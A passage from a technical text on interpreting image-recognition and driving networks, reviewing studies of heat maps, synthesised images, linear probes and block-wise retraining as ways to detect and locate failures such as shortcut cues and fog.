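The reverse inference holds under stricter conditions. In a network whose layers form a single chain, each layer receives only the output of the one below. If every channel is zero along a lane line, later layers can only infer the line's position from its surroundings. An engineer who relies on this must check the numerical values of every channel after the ReLU, since a weak activation can look black.

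### Faults that activation maps can expose

Activation maps are useful for finding dead channels, which never respond to any image. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the edge filter's sum cannot exceed 3. If training pushes its bias below −3, its activation is zero for every image and its map is always black. A single black map is weak evidence that a channel is dead, because the channel may respond only to rare patterns. If a channel responds to 1 per cent of images, the chance of seeing no response in 300 random images is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A few hundred varied images are therefore enough to separate most dead channels from those that respond rarely.

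Maps can also show saturation, where a signal has reached its limit and no longer reflects differences in the scene. A uniform increase in brightness leaves the edge filter's output unchanged only if no pixel value reaches its maximum. Samak and colleagues brightened training images by up to 100 steps on a scale of 255, and cut off any value above 255. On the usual patch, with columns of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the largest increase raises the left column to 0.79 and would raise the right one to 1.19, but that value is cut off at 1. The sum falls from 1.2 to about 0.62, and the activation from 0.7 to 0.12. Low sun can saturate a camera in the same way, and a map on a shared scale would show the lane line fading where the image is overexposed.

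The first layer's weights are a useful check on training. Yosinski and colleagues note that filters for edges and colour patches are so common that researchers who find anything else suspect a software bug or badly chosen training settings. Researchers learn little about a network from finding the usual filters, since nearly all networks have them, but their absence is a good reason to look for a fault.

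Finally, a map can suggest a hypothesis to test by experiment. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, saw false patterns in an early layer, changed the filters, and measured a lower error. Similarly, the agent that selects ten patches chose them mostly from the left side of the road. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the track, a closed loop that the car always drives anticlockwise. The agent may therefore have learned a rule that works mainly for left-hand bends. An engineer could test this by running the same agent on mirrored tracks and comparing the scores.

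## Controlled tests of heat maps and synthesised images as failure detectors

To measure how well heat maps and synthesised images reveal faults, researchers plant a known defect in a network, give the pictures to people or to a scoring program, and count how often the defect is found. An engineer who notices a suspicious pattern in a picture and tests it by experiment learns whether one network has one fault, but not how often such pictures raise the right suspicion or how many faults go unnoticed.

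Researchers who plant a cue must first check that the network relies on it, for example by adding the cue to new images and counting how many outputs change. They must also include networks without defects, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every network would appear to detect defects perfectly.

### How Grad-CAM and activation maximisation work

Grad-CAM, the best-known heat map method, extends class activation mapping (CAM). CAM applies to classifiers that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer and multiply each average by a learned weight for each class. Suppose that, for the class "cow", a channel that responds to grass has a weight of 0.6 and an activation of 3 in the background, and a channel that responds to hide has a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 5 on the animal. The heat map is then brighter on the grass (0.6 × 3 = 1.8) than on the cow (0.2 × 5 = 1.0),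 although the hide channel has the stronger activation.

Grad-CAM's weights, as explained earlier, are average derivatives of the output, so it also works for networks that don't average their feature maps. For networks that do, the two methods agree. Let w_k be the class weight of channel k, A_k its activations and N the number of positions:

```
y = sum over k of w_k × (1/N) × (sum of A_k over positions)
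∂y/∂A_k = w_k / N   at every position
```

The average of these derivatives is w_k/N, so Grad-CAM's map differs from CAM's only by a constant factor and the final ReLU.

In a steering network with fully connected layers, the derivative can differ between positions, so averaging it can hide a channel. Suppose a lane-line channel raises the steering output by 0.5 per unit of activation on the left half of the image and lowers it by 0.5 on the right half. The average derivative is 0, so the channel contributes nothing to the heat map even though the steering output depends on it.

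Activation maximisation is the technical name for the procedure, described earlier, that creates synthesised images. Written as a formula, it searches for the image x that maximises

```
a(x) − λ × R(x)
```

where a(x) is the activation of a unit, or the average over a whole feature map, R(x) is a penalty on noisy or extreme images, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

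Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a shortcut cue in the training data of a network that tells birds from dogs, pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell skies from bamboo forests with no animals in them with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

An ideal heat map for this network would mark the background and leave the animal blank. The researchers compared the maps of 15 methods with this ideal, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for random noise. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second reference, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own heat map of the empty background. VarGrad scored 0.98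 against the second reference and 0.075 against the first. The first reference is fairer because the second is partly made from the tested method's own output. For most of the methods, the scores against the first reference still support the researchers' conclusion that heat maps can reveal a background cue. The 15 methods did not include Grad-CAM.

People used the maps less effectively than the scores would suggest. In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. With two of the three heat map methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants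 noticed that the defective network's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

Participants more firmly rejected other defective networks, such as one trained with wrong labels, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A steering network that relies on roadside trees makes no visible errors in its training town, so its reviewers would have to detect the problem from the heat maps alone.

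Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether heat maps reveal an out-of-distribution input. They gave small pictures of clothes to a network trained on clothes and to three others, trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. For plain gradients, the maps from the other networks had an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70 with the map from the clothes network, but the rank correlation between the pixels' importance in the two maps was practically zero. The maps probably looked alike because they all contained the outline of the garment. A heat map of a foggy road could look normal for the same reason, even if the network can't steer in fog.

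### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user, unlike the researchers in the background experiment, does not know where to look. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each training set, they added an extra cue to the images of one class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

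To check whether a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as defective if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue and every class.

They then showed both kinds of network images with the tag and compared the heat maps with a picture that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) for networks that rely on the tag and networks that ignore it:

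| Method | Hands: relies | Hands: ignores | Knees: relies | Knees: ignores | Dogs: relies | Dogs: ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the untrained-network check described earlier, scored highest for both kinds of network. A bright tag in one of these maps is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

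To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of defective and sound networks on images without the cue. If the maps look the same, they can't warn the user. The maps looked much alike for Guided Backpropagation (SSIM 0.64 to 0.75) but differed considerably for the other three methods (SSIM 0.32 to 0.42). This difference is still hard to use as a warning, because an engineer usually has only one network to inspect, and two sound networks with different random starts may also produce different maps.

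This part of the experiment applies to some driving faults better than others. If a network learned to use a rare kind of roadwork sign as a cue, most test frames would lack the sign, and their heat maps could not reveal that the network relies on it. Trees along the bends appear in nearly every frame, so the maps might highlight them. The engineer would then have to decide whether a highlighted tree indicates a fault.

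The researchers tested that kind of judgement with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. Apart from a control condition with predictions only, participants saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV measures how strongly a class output depends on a concept, such as stripes, for which the user supplies example pictures.
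- Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation | Sound, uninformed | Defective, uninformed | Sound, informed | Defective, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation brought uninformed participants' rating of the defective network below 3. The heat maps lowered it by a point compared with predictions alone, so they raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the network. Among informed participants, only TCAV led to a rejection, and it requires the user to name the concept in advance.

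Researchers dispute how general the negative result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unsuspected cues, and proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. A method's maps could, for instance, change in a consistent way that a program detects but a person overlooks. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a planted cue to check whether tests of a method's faithfulness to the network help users choose a method. A smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients did better in those tests than the plain version, and the paper considers it the most promising for finding the planted cue. Neither paper solves the problem of false alarms in the dog photographs.

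### A hundred networks that learned their own shortcuts

Planted cues are artificial because researchers choose them and make them almost perfectly reliable. In *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks*, Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues (2024) instead let shortcuts arise on their own in a physics problem where the right cue is known.

In this problem, particles hop along a chain of sites with two alternating hopping strengths, and the ratio of these strengths determines which of two phases the chain is in. In the topological phase, some quantum states sit at the ends of the chain. These edge states reliably indicate the phase even when the hopping strengths vary randomly from site to site, as long as this disorder is not too strong. The network has to name the phase from a picture in which each column shows where one state is located, with the edge states in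 the two middle columns.

The researchers trained 100 convolutional networks, differing only in their random starting weights, on chains without disorder. Every network classified the training data perfectly and scored about 95 per cent or more on new chains without disorder. On disordered chains, 5 networks averaged 84 per cent and the other 95 averaged 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. The 95 had done slightly better than the 5 on chains without disorder, at 97 against 95.5 per cent. When the researchers added slightly disordered chains to the training data, 22 of 100 networks generalised.

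Heat maps made with CAM helped explain the failures. Most networks relied on columns other than the edge states. The shape of these columns also changes with the phase in clean chains, but it stops predicting the phase under weak disorder. Networks that used the edge states were more likely to generalise. But one network whose map focused on the edge states scored 52.3 per cent on disordered chains, and another that did not use them scored 91.7 per cent. Grad-CAM gave the same results. Cybiński and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive and say it can indicate only a tendency. They made the maps on clean data, and warn that the method is unreliable on noisy inputs, which are the ones that matter for generalisation.

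Even a real tendency would be of little use when so few networks generalise. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of the generalising networks and 20 per cent of the failing ones have maps that focus on the edge states. That makes 4 of the 5 generalising networks and 19 of the 95 failing ones. An engineer who picks a network with such a map has a 4 in 23 chance, or 17 per cent, of getting one that generalises. This is better than the 5 per cent chance from picking at random, but it would be a poor reason to deploy the network.

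### Can people predict a unit from its synthesised images?

A heat map concerns one input image, while a synthesised image is supposed to show what a unit responds to in general. If it does, a person who has studied the synthesised image should be able to predict how the unit will respond to other pictures.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthesised images with ordinary photographs as explanations of feature maps in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants studied reference images that strongly or weakly activate one feature map. They then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and chose the one they thought had the high activation. They were right 82 per cent of the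 time with synthesised reference images and 92 per cent with photographs, against 50 per cent for guessing. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. With a single reference image, they were right 65 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 73 per cent with photographs.

The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 others gave the same result, and people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than laypeople. Feature maps that experts had picked as especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones. Synthesised images therefore carry information about a unit, but searching the data set for strongly activating photographs is simpler and gives more information.

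Supporters of synthesised images could reply that photographs mix features that occur together, such as a dog's eyes and its face, while a synthesised image isolates the feature that causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took two copies of a strongly activating photograph and placed a square patch where it lowered the unit's activation most in one and least in the other. They then asked participants which copy activated the unit more strongly.

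Participants were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images, 68 per cent with synthesised ones, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs and other alternatives. The advantage supporters had claimed for synthesised images was one or two points here, within the margin of error. Two of the researchers also took the test and did no better with synthesised images than with the alternatives.

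Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. The networks had 6.8 to 89 million weights and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Participants found no network easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some newer designs were harder. With photographs as references, they were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network.

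This success depended on choosing extreme photographs for the test. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with the same reference images, but took the photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. A person who can recognise what excites a unit most may therefore be unable to predict its response to a picture that excites it only slightly less. This matters for weather because fog often reduces a strong activation to a moderate or weak one.

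The study excluded the first convolutional layer because its filter weights can be displayed directly. In most networks, a layer's position made little difference to how easy it was to interpret. In the two CLIP networks, which were trained on 400 million images, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. All nine networks are several years old, but nothing in the results suggests that scale alone would make newer ones easier to interpret.

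### What the maximum of a unit leaves open

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives an empirical and a mathematical reason why knowing a unit's most exciting image is of so little use just below its maximum activation.

For the empirical part, they used units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class. If a synthesised image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate the earlier layers much as photographs of cats do. The researchers compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity between synthesised images and photographs of the same class was close to 0, about as low as between photographs of a cat and an airplane.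 It rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues accept some difference in the early layers, since a synthesised image has unnatural colours and textures, but argue that a useful image should at least match in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. They tested one network and one standard procedure. They point out that passing the check would not prove an image trustworthy.

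The theorem in the mathematical part covers a user who knows exactly which images give a unit its maximum and minimum activations, and what those activations are. Whatever the user predicts from this, there is another unit with the same maximum and minimum whose activation, for some image, is at least half the full range away from the prediction. Guessing the midpoint of the range for every image is never off by more than that. Functions with the same extremes can differ widely in between. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰ both run from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second about 0.12.

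The same limit applies to neural networks and even to a weighted sum of several pixels. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the image that maximises such a sum is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size. The bias does not affect this image either. The two edge filters compared earlier therefore have the same synthesised image, although only one of them responds to the lane line in dense fog.

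The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that synthesised images usually mislead. Trained networks are not the worst case, and the participants who scored 82 per cent clearly learned something from the images. The results of the two approaches agree that the images are informative near the maximum. The theorem also does not rule out a guarantee for people who know more about the unit, such as a strict limit on how fast its activation can change with the input.

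Anyone who controls a network can alter it so that its synthesised images show something unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. This makes the images a poor basis for an outside audit.

### Faults that synthesised images helped to find

The controlled tests measure how well people answer a given question using a given picture. They do not measure whether an expert who explores a network freely can find something new, though there are good examples of experts doing so.

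Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built an overview of what InceptionV1 responds to. They passed a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations of all channels at one random position in each. They arranged these million lists of activations on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average. They also estimated which classes each cell's activations support.

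They could compare two classes to see which cells separate them. When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", one cell on the wok side resembled noodles. This suggested that the network treats noodles as evidence for a wok, probably because more training pictures show noodles with woks than with frying pans. When they pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, the score for "frying pan" fell, though less than in some of their other examples. Pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", because one detector responded to both the ball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and mouth.

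They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and about two in five images switched to the intended class. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that it did not work merely by covering up the original object. They had used the atlas to find associations that they had not planted and did not already know about, and the experiment confirmed that these associations affect the output.

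The exercise cannot show how many associations the atlas missed. Carter and colleagues chose their examples for the article. They say that not every comparison yields such a patch and that other methods would find patches more systematically. An atlas, like an activation map, covers only the conditions in the images chosen for it. It also depends on the settings of the program that arranges the plane. The researchers found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks, and choosing the more robust of two driving networks would require that kind of comparison.

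The most direct evidence on driving comes from Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Ordinary activation maximisation produced images unlike any real scene for the agents they studied, so they trained a second network to generate realistic scenes from 100 numbers, using 10,000 frames recorded while the agent was acting. They then searched for the 100 numbers whose scene best met a chosen goal, such as a very low predicted future reward.

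They applied this to an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The agent received images in which each pixel carried an object label. Sixteen synthesised scenes with a low expected reward included other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people is bad. When they put it in a second environment, where pedestrians walked into the road while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

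The test confirmed the prediction, but the synthesised scenes may have lacked pedestrians for another reason. The generator learned from frames in which nobody stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to produce such a scene, whatever the agent had learned. In that case the pictures showed a gap in the training data, and the drive in the second environment showed the fault in the agent.

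Their finding on Seaquest, a submarine video game, avoids this doubt. Scenes in which the agent strongly favoured a given action often showed a nearly empty oxygen tank, whether or not that action was to surface. This suggested that the agent did not understand that it had to surface for air, and in actual games suffocation was its main cause of death. The researchers note that someone could have found the flaw by going through the 10,000 frames, but that reviewing a handful of synthesised scenes was much quicker.

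### Do features become clearer when a network generalises?

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, offer evidence for a closer link between interpretability and robustness. They studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a game with program-generated levels in which a character dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin. They worked out which features of the network detect which hazards, then edited the network and checked which hazards now caused the agent to fail. An edit that produces the predicted failure is strong evidence that they understood the feature.

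They also found that as the training levels grew more varied, the network's features became easier to interpret and its performance on new levels improved. Their diversity hypothesis is that, in general, varied training makes features interpretable. If it holds widely, an engineer could treat interpretable features as a sign that the training was varied enough for the network to generalise.

The 2023 results of Zimmermann and colleagues count against applying this to image classifiers, because training on 400 million varied web images instead of 1 million did not make a network's units easier for people to interpret. The two findings may be compatible, since a game agent trained on a few levels can memorise them, while a million photographs may already be varied enough that more variety adds little. One generator produces all the CoinRun levels, so a new level is a milder change than a new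 town or the first snowfall. The correlation also does not show that an individual network with clear features will generalise, just as a focus on edge states did not show this in the physics experiment.

### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthesised images for exploratory but not confirmatory use, and the evidence supports the same advice for heat maps. Exploratory use means looking for a hypothesis, such as "this network takes noodles for a sign of a wok". A wrong hypothesis does little harm, because the next step is an experiment that doesn't depend on the picture, as when the researchers pasted noodles into photographs or released distracted pedestrians. Confirmatory use means treating the picture as the result, for example by approving a steering network because its heat maps mark the lane lines, and any defect the heat maps miss then reaches the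 road.

Engineers who want to use pictures to approve networks could measure how reliable their own reviews are. For example, they could train ten copies of a steering network on recordings in which roadside trees predict the bends, and ten on recordings in which they don't. After checking which copies rely on the trees, they would give the heat maps of all 20 to reviewers who don't know which is which. Suppose the reviewers flag 8 of the 10 networks that rely on the trees and 5 of the 10 that don't. If half of all the steering networks under review rely on the trees, one that passes still has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 29 per cent chance of relying on them. With ten networks of each kind, the estimate would be rough, and it would apply only to this cue and this network design.

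## Measurements of activations that locate or predict failure

When a steering network drives badly in fog, engineers want to know where in the network the failure arises so they can repair it. Before they use a network in fog for the first time, they want to know whether it will fail. Pictures of the activations tend to blur these two questions, because a black map of a lane edge looks like both the location of a fault and a sign that the car will crash. Researchers can answer the questions separately with numbers computed from the same activations, and they can check each answer.

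### Linear probes, layer by layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that engineers train on the activations of one layer while the network's own weights stay fixed. To probe for the direction of a bend, they run labelled road images through the network, record the layer's activations a1 to an for each image, and fit weights w and a constant b by logistic regression:

```
P(right bend) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1·a1 + … + wn·an + b)))
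```

The probe's accuracy on images left out of the fitting shows how well a weighted sum of the layer's activations separates right bends from left ones. Repeating the measurement at every layer shows where the information appears and where it is lost.

A probe fitted on clear images and tested on foggy ones shows whether the information keeps the same form in fog, while a probe fitted on foggy images and tested on other foggy images shows whether the information is there at all. If fog only shrinks a channel's activations, the first probe may fail while the second succeeds. If the ReLU has set the whole channel to zero, neither probe can use that channel.

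Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers fit separate probes for each condition and measure these accuracies in per cent:

| Source of the answer | Clear, training town | Fog | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the second convolutional layer | 75 | 58 | 74 |
| Probe on the fifth convolutional layer | 97 | 61 | 95 |
| The network's own output | 98 | 60 | 63 |

In fog, much of the information is already missing in the second layer, and the later layers do not recover it. In the new town, the information is still present in the fifth layer, so the failure arises in the layers that compute the steering. A unit in the second layer depends on too small a patch of the image to detect a bend, so the 75 per cent in clear weather does not indicate a fault, and only the comparison between conditions is informative.

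However, a probe fitted on images of the new town can mislead. If the trees there stand on the inside of the bends, the probe can reach 95 per cent accuracy from the trees rather than the lane lines. The probe is evidence that the layer encodes the lane lines only if the fitting images have trees equally often on the inside and the outside of both left and right bends.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used balanced images to probe networks that had learned a shortcut. Each image was a stack of two small pictures. The lower one, such as a coat or a dress, determined the label, and the upper one, a handwritten 0 or 1, agreed with the label in 95, 99 or 100 per cent of the training images. With 100 per cent agreement, the trained network got every image wrong in at least one of the groups where the two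 pictures conflicted, but a probe on its last convolutional layer could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. The probe also did well in every other case except cars and trucks with 100 per cent agreement.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of activations, so engineers can replace it with a probe. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the last layer of a trained network and fitted a new one on a small set of images in which every combination of label and shortcut cue was equally common.

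Their main test used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto pictures of land or water, with 95 per cent of the training birds on their usual background. They report the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The results in per cent, with a second test in which hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut cue, were:

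| | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Hair colour, worst group | Hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| New last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Retraining one layer did about as well as training the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst group, which reached 91.4 and 88.9 per cent accuracy on the worst groups in the two tests. Average accuracy fell both times because the average weights each group by its frequency in training, where the shortcut cue helps.

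The ordinary network had learned to recognise the birds themselves. In a related experiment, researchers trained a network on images in which each kind of bird always appeared on the same kind of background. It scored 38.4 per cent on its worst group, but 94 per cent when they put the same birds on plain grey.

The repair requires balanced images, as the two-cue example of lane lines and trees shows. If engineers retrain the last layer only on images from the town with reversed trees, the best weights are 1 for the lane cue and −2 for the tree cue. Accuracy rises from 9.0 to 98.7 per cent in that town but falls from 98.7 to 9.0 per cent in the original town. With equal numbers of images from both towns, the tree cue no longer predicts the label, so its weight becomes 0 and accuracy is 84.1 per cent in both.

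Engineers have to know the shortcut cue to balance the images. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work that relaxes this requirement by retraining the last layer on held-out training images and giving more weight to those with a high loss. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical images and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. If the shortcut cue and the reliable one are mixed in the same activations, a new last layer cannot separate them completely.

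### Which block to retrain

If the fault lies in the early layers, a new last layer should help little. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this directly. They trained a classifier on a large data set, then continued the training of one block of layers on a small labelled sample from the new conditions, with all other weights frozen. They did this for each block in turn and compared the results with retraining everything. The accuracies in per cent were:

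| Shift | No retraining | All layers | Best single block | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| New subtypes, such as other vegetables | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| Bird and background no longer linked | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| Hair colour and gender no longer linked | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

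Retraining one block did better than retraining the whole network in every row, though sometimes by only a point or two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small samples, because retraining every layer on few images can overwrite useful things the network learned before. In their tests on small photographs, the advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as the sample grew.

The fog example shows why the first block can undo a corruption. In the dense fog described earlier, the edge filter outputs 0 for a lane edge and for a blank wall alike, so no change to the last layer could recover the edge from this filter. Multiplying the filter's weights by 2.5 restores its sum from 0.48 to 1.2 and its activation to 0.7. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for a network with two layers of weights, B and v. If a corruption multiplies the image x by an invertible matrix A, new first-layer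 weights cancel it:

```
clean image:      v · ReLU(B x)
corrupted image:  v · ReLU((B A⁻¹)(A x)) = v · ReLU(B x)
```

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern without labels. They adapted a network to a stream of small corrupted photographs by making its predictions more confident. Accuracy rose from 67.8 to 75.4 per cent when they changed only the first layer, and stayed at 67.8 per cent when they changed only the last. Changing every layer on corrupted ImageNet photographs reduced accuracy from 46.5 to 1.8 per cent.

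### A diagnostic rule, tried on fog and a new town

These results suggest a rule for locating a failure. Engineers collect a few hundred labelled images from the new conditions, retrain one block at a time on some of them, and test each version on the rest. If retraining the first block recovers most of the lost accuracy, the new conditions have changed the network's input signals. If retraining the last layer does, the information reaches the end of the network, but the final weights are poorly suited to the new conditions. Recovery from retraining a middle block suggests new kinds of objects. If nothing helps, the images may no longer contain the cue needed to classify them, or the sample may be too small.

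Lee and colleagues tested the rule on faults with a known location by adding random noise to the weights of one block. When they damaged the first block, retraining it brought accuracy to 92.5 per cent, while retraining the last layer brought it to only 33.7 per cent. When they damaged the last layer, retraining the block before it worked about as well as retraining the last layer itself (92.0 against 91.8 per cent). Restoring accuracy by retraining a late block therefore does not show which of the late layers is at fault.

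For fog, the rule points to the first block, and earlier evidence supports this. Re-estimating normalisation statistics recovers part of the loss, and Wenzel and colleagues repaired a steering system for other weathers by retraining only its perception half. As with re-estimated statistics, though, one correction cannot suit both the near and the far road. The factor of 2.5 is right for a transmission of 0.4, but on the road just ahead, where the transmission is 0.9, the filter's sum would be 1.2 × 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.7 and its activation 2.2 instead of 0.7. Later layers may therefore have to make part of the correction. The table above averages over many corruptions, so it does not show results for fog alone. In *Mint*, adapting a transformer's first layer to corruptions helped no more than adapting its last block.

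The cause of failure in a new town is less clear. If the network failed because it relied on trees, retraining the last layer on balanced images should restore the steering. In the closest test by Lee and colleagues, they applied a classifier of buildings and land use in satellite images to images from other regions and years. Its accuracy was 35.5 per cent without retraining, 36.9 with a new last layer, 36.0 with a retrained first layer, and 44.9 with the last three blocks retrained. They suggest that the shape and spacing of buildings differ between regions, which would affect the middle and late layers. The results varied by several points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that a change of place mainly affects the last layer.

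On microscope images from new hospitals, which differ in lighting, retraining only the first layer of the same kind of network raised accuracy from 86.2 to 95.6 per cent, more than any other choice of layers. A new hospital and a new town are both changes of location, but they call for different repairs. Engineers therefore cannot tell which layers are at fault just from knowing that the town is new, and have to run the test on their own network. Lee and colleagues studied only classifiers, so the rule is still a hypothesis for steering.

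Retraining one block at a time takes as many runs as there are blocks. Lee and colleagues found an indicator that takes less computation, the size of each layer's gradient on the new images divided by the size of its weights. In their noise experiment this ratio was consistently highest in the damaged block.

*Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for finding faults in single units by comparing each unit's strongest activations before and after a shift. In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, and the researchers then swapped the colours between digits. A unit that responded to digit shape reached 71.3 per cent of its former maximum. Two units that responded to colour reached 91 and 83.5 per cent, but now for the wrong digits. A unit that still responds strongly can therefore be the source of the error, and comparing the brightness of two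 activation maps would not reveal this.

### An invariance score for unseen orientations

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, measured whether units respond to an object in the same way when it turns. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects, such as models of airplanes. Between 10 and 40 of these appeared in training at every orientation, and the rest only in a narrow range of orientations. For each unit and object, the score compares the average activation at the seen orientations with that at a set of unseen ones:

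```
invariance = 1 − |a_unseen − a_seen| / (a_unseen + a_seen)
```

A unit with activations of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 1 − 0.2/1.4 = 0.86, and one with 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.22. Two tiny activations could also give a high score, so Cooper and colleagues counted only cases where both averages were in the top 5 per cent of all activations. They then averaged the scores over the units in the layer before the classifier.

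Networks with higher scores recognised more objects at unseen orientations. Both scores and accuracy were high for orientations that look like a familiar view rotated within the picture. They were low for many other orientations, where accuracy was at or below chance. The results held for convolutional networks and a transformer.

The score is of limited use as a forecast because calculating it requires images at the unseen orientations, and engineers who have such images with labels can measure the accuracy directly. But Cooper and colleagues also found that the scores of objects seen at every orientation were usually within about 0.1 of the scores of the other objects. If the same held for weather, engineers with clear and foggy recordings of some streets could measure invariance there and use it to estimate invariance for streets recorded only in clear weather. Cooper and colleagues did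 not test such a forecast.

A rule that uses no activations also did well. Cooper and colleagues combined the angle between a new orientation and the nearest familiar one with measures of rotation within the picture and of similar silhouettes. In every condition, the result had a correlation above 0.8 with the network's accuracy at each orientation. Because they fitted the rule to those same accuracies, the correlation overstates how well it would forecast accuracy, but an activation-based score should still beat it.

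### Forecasts from in-distribution data alone

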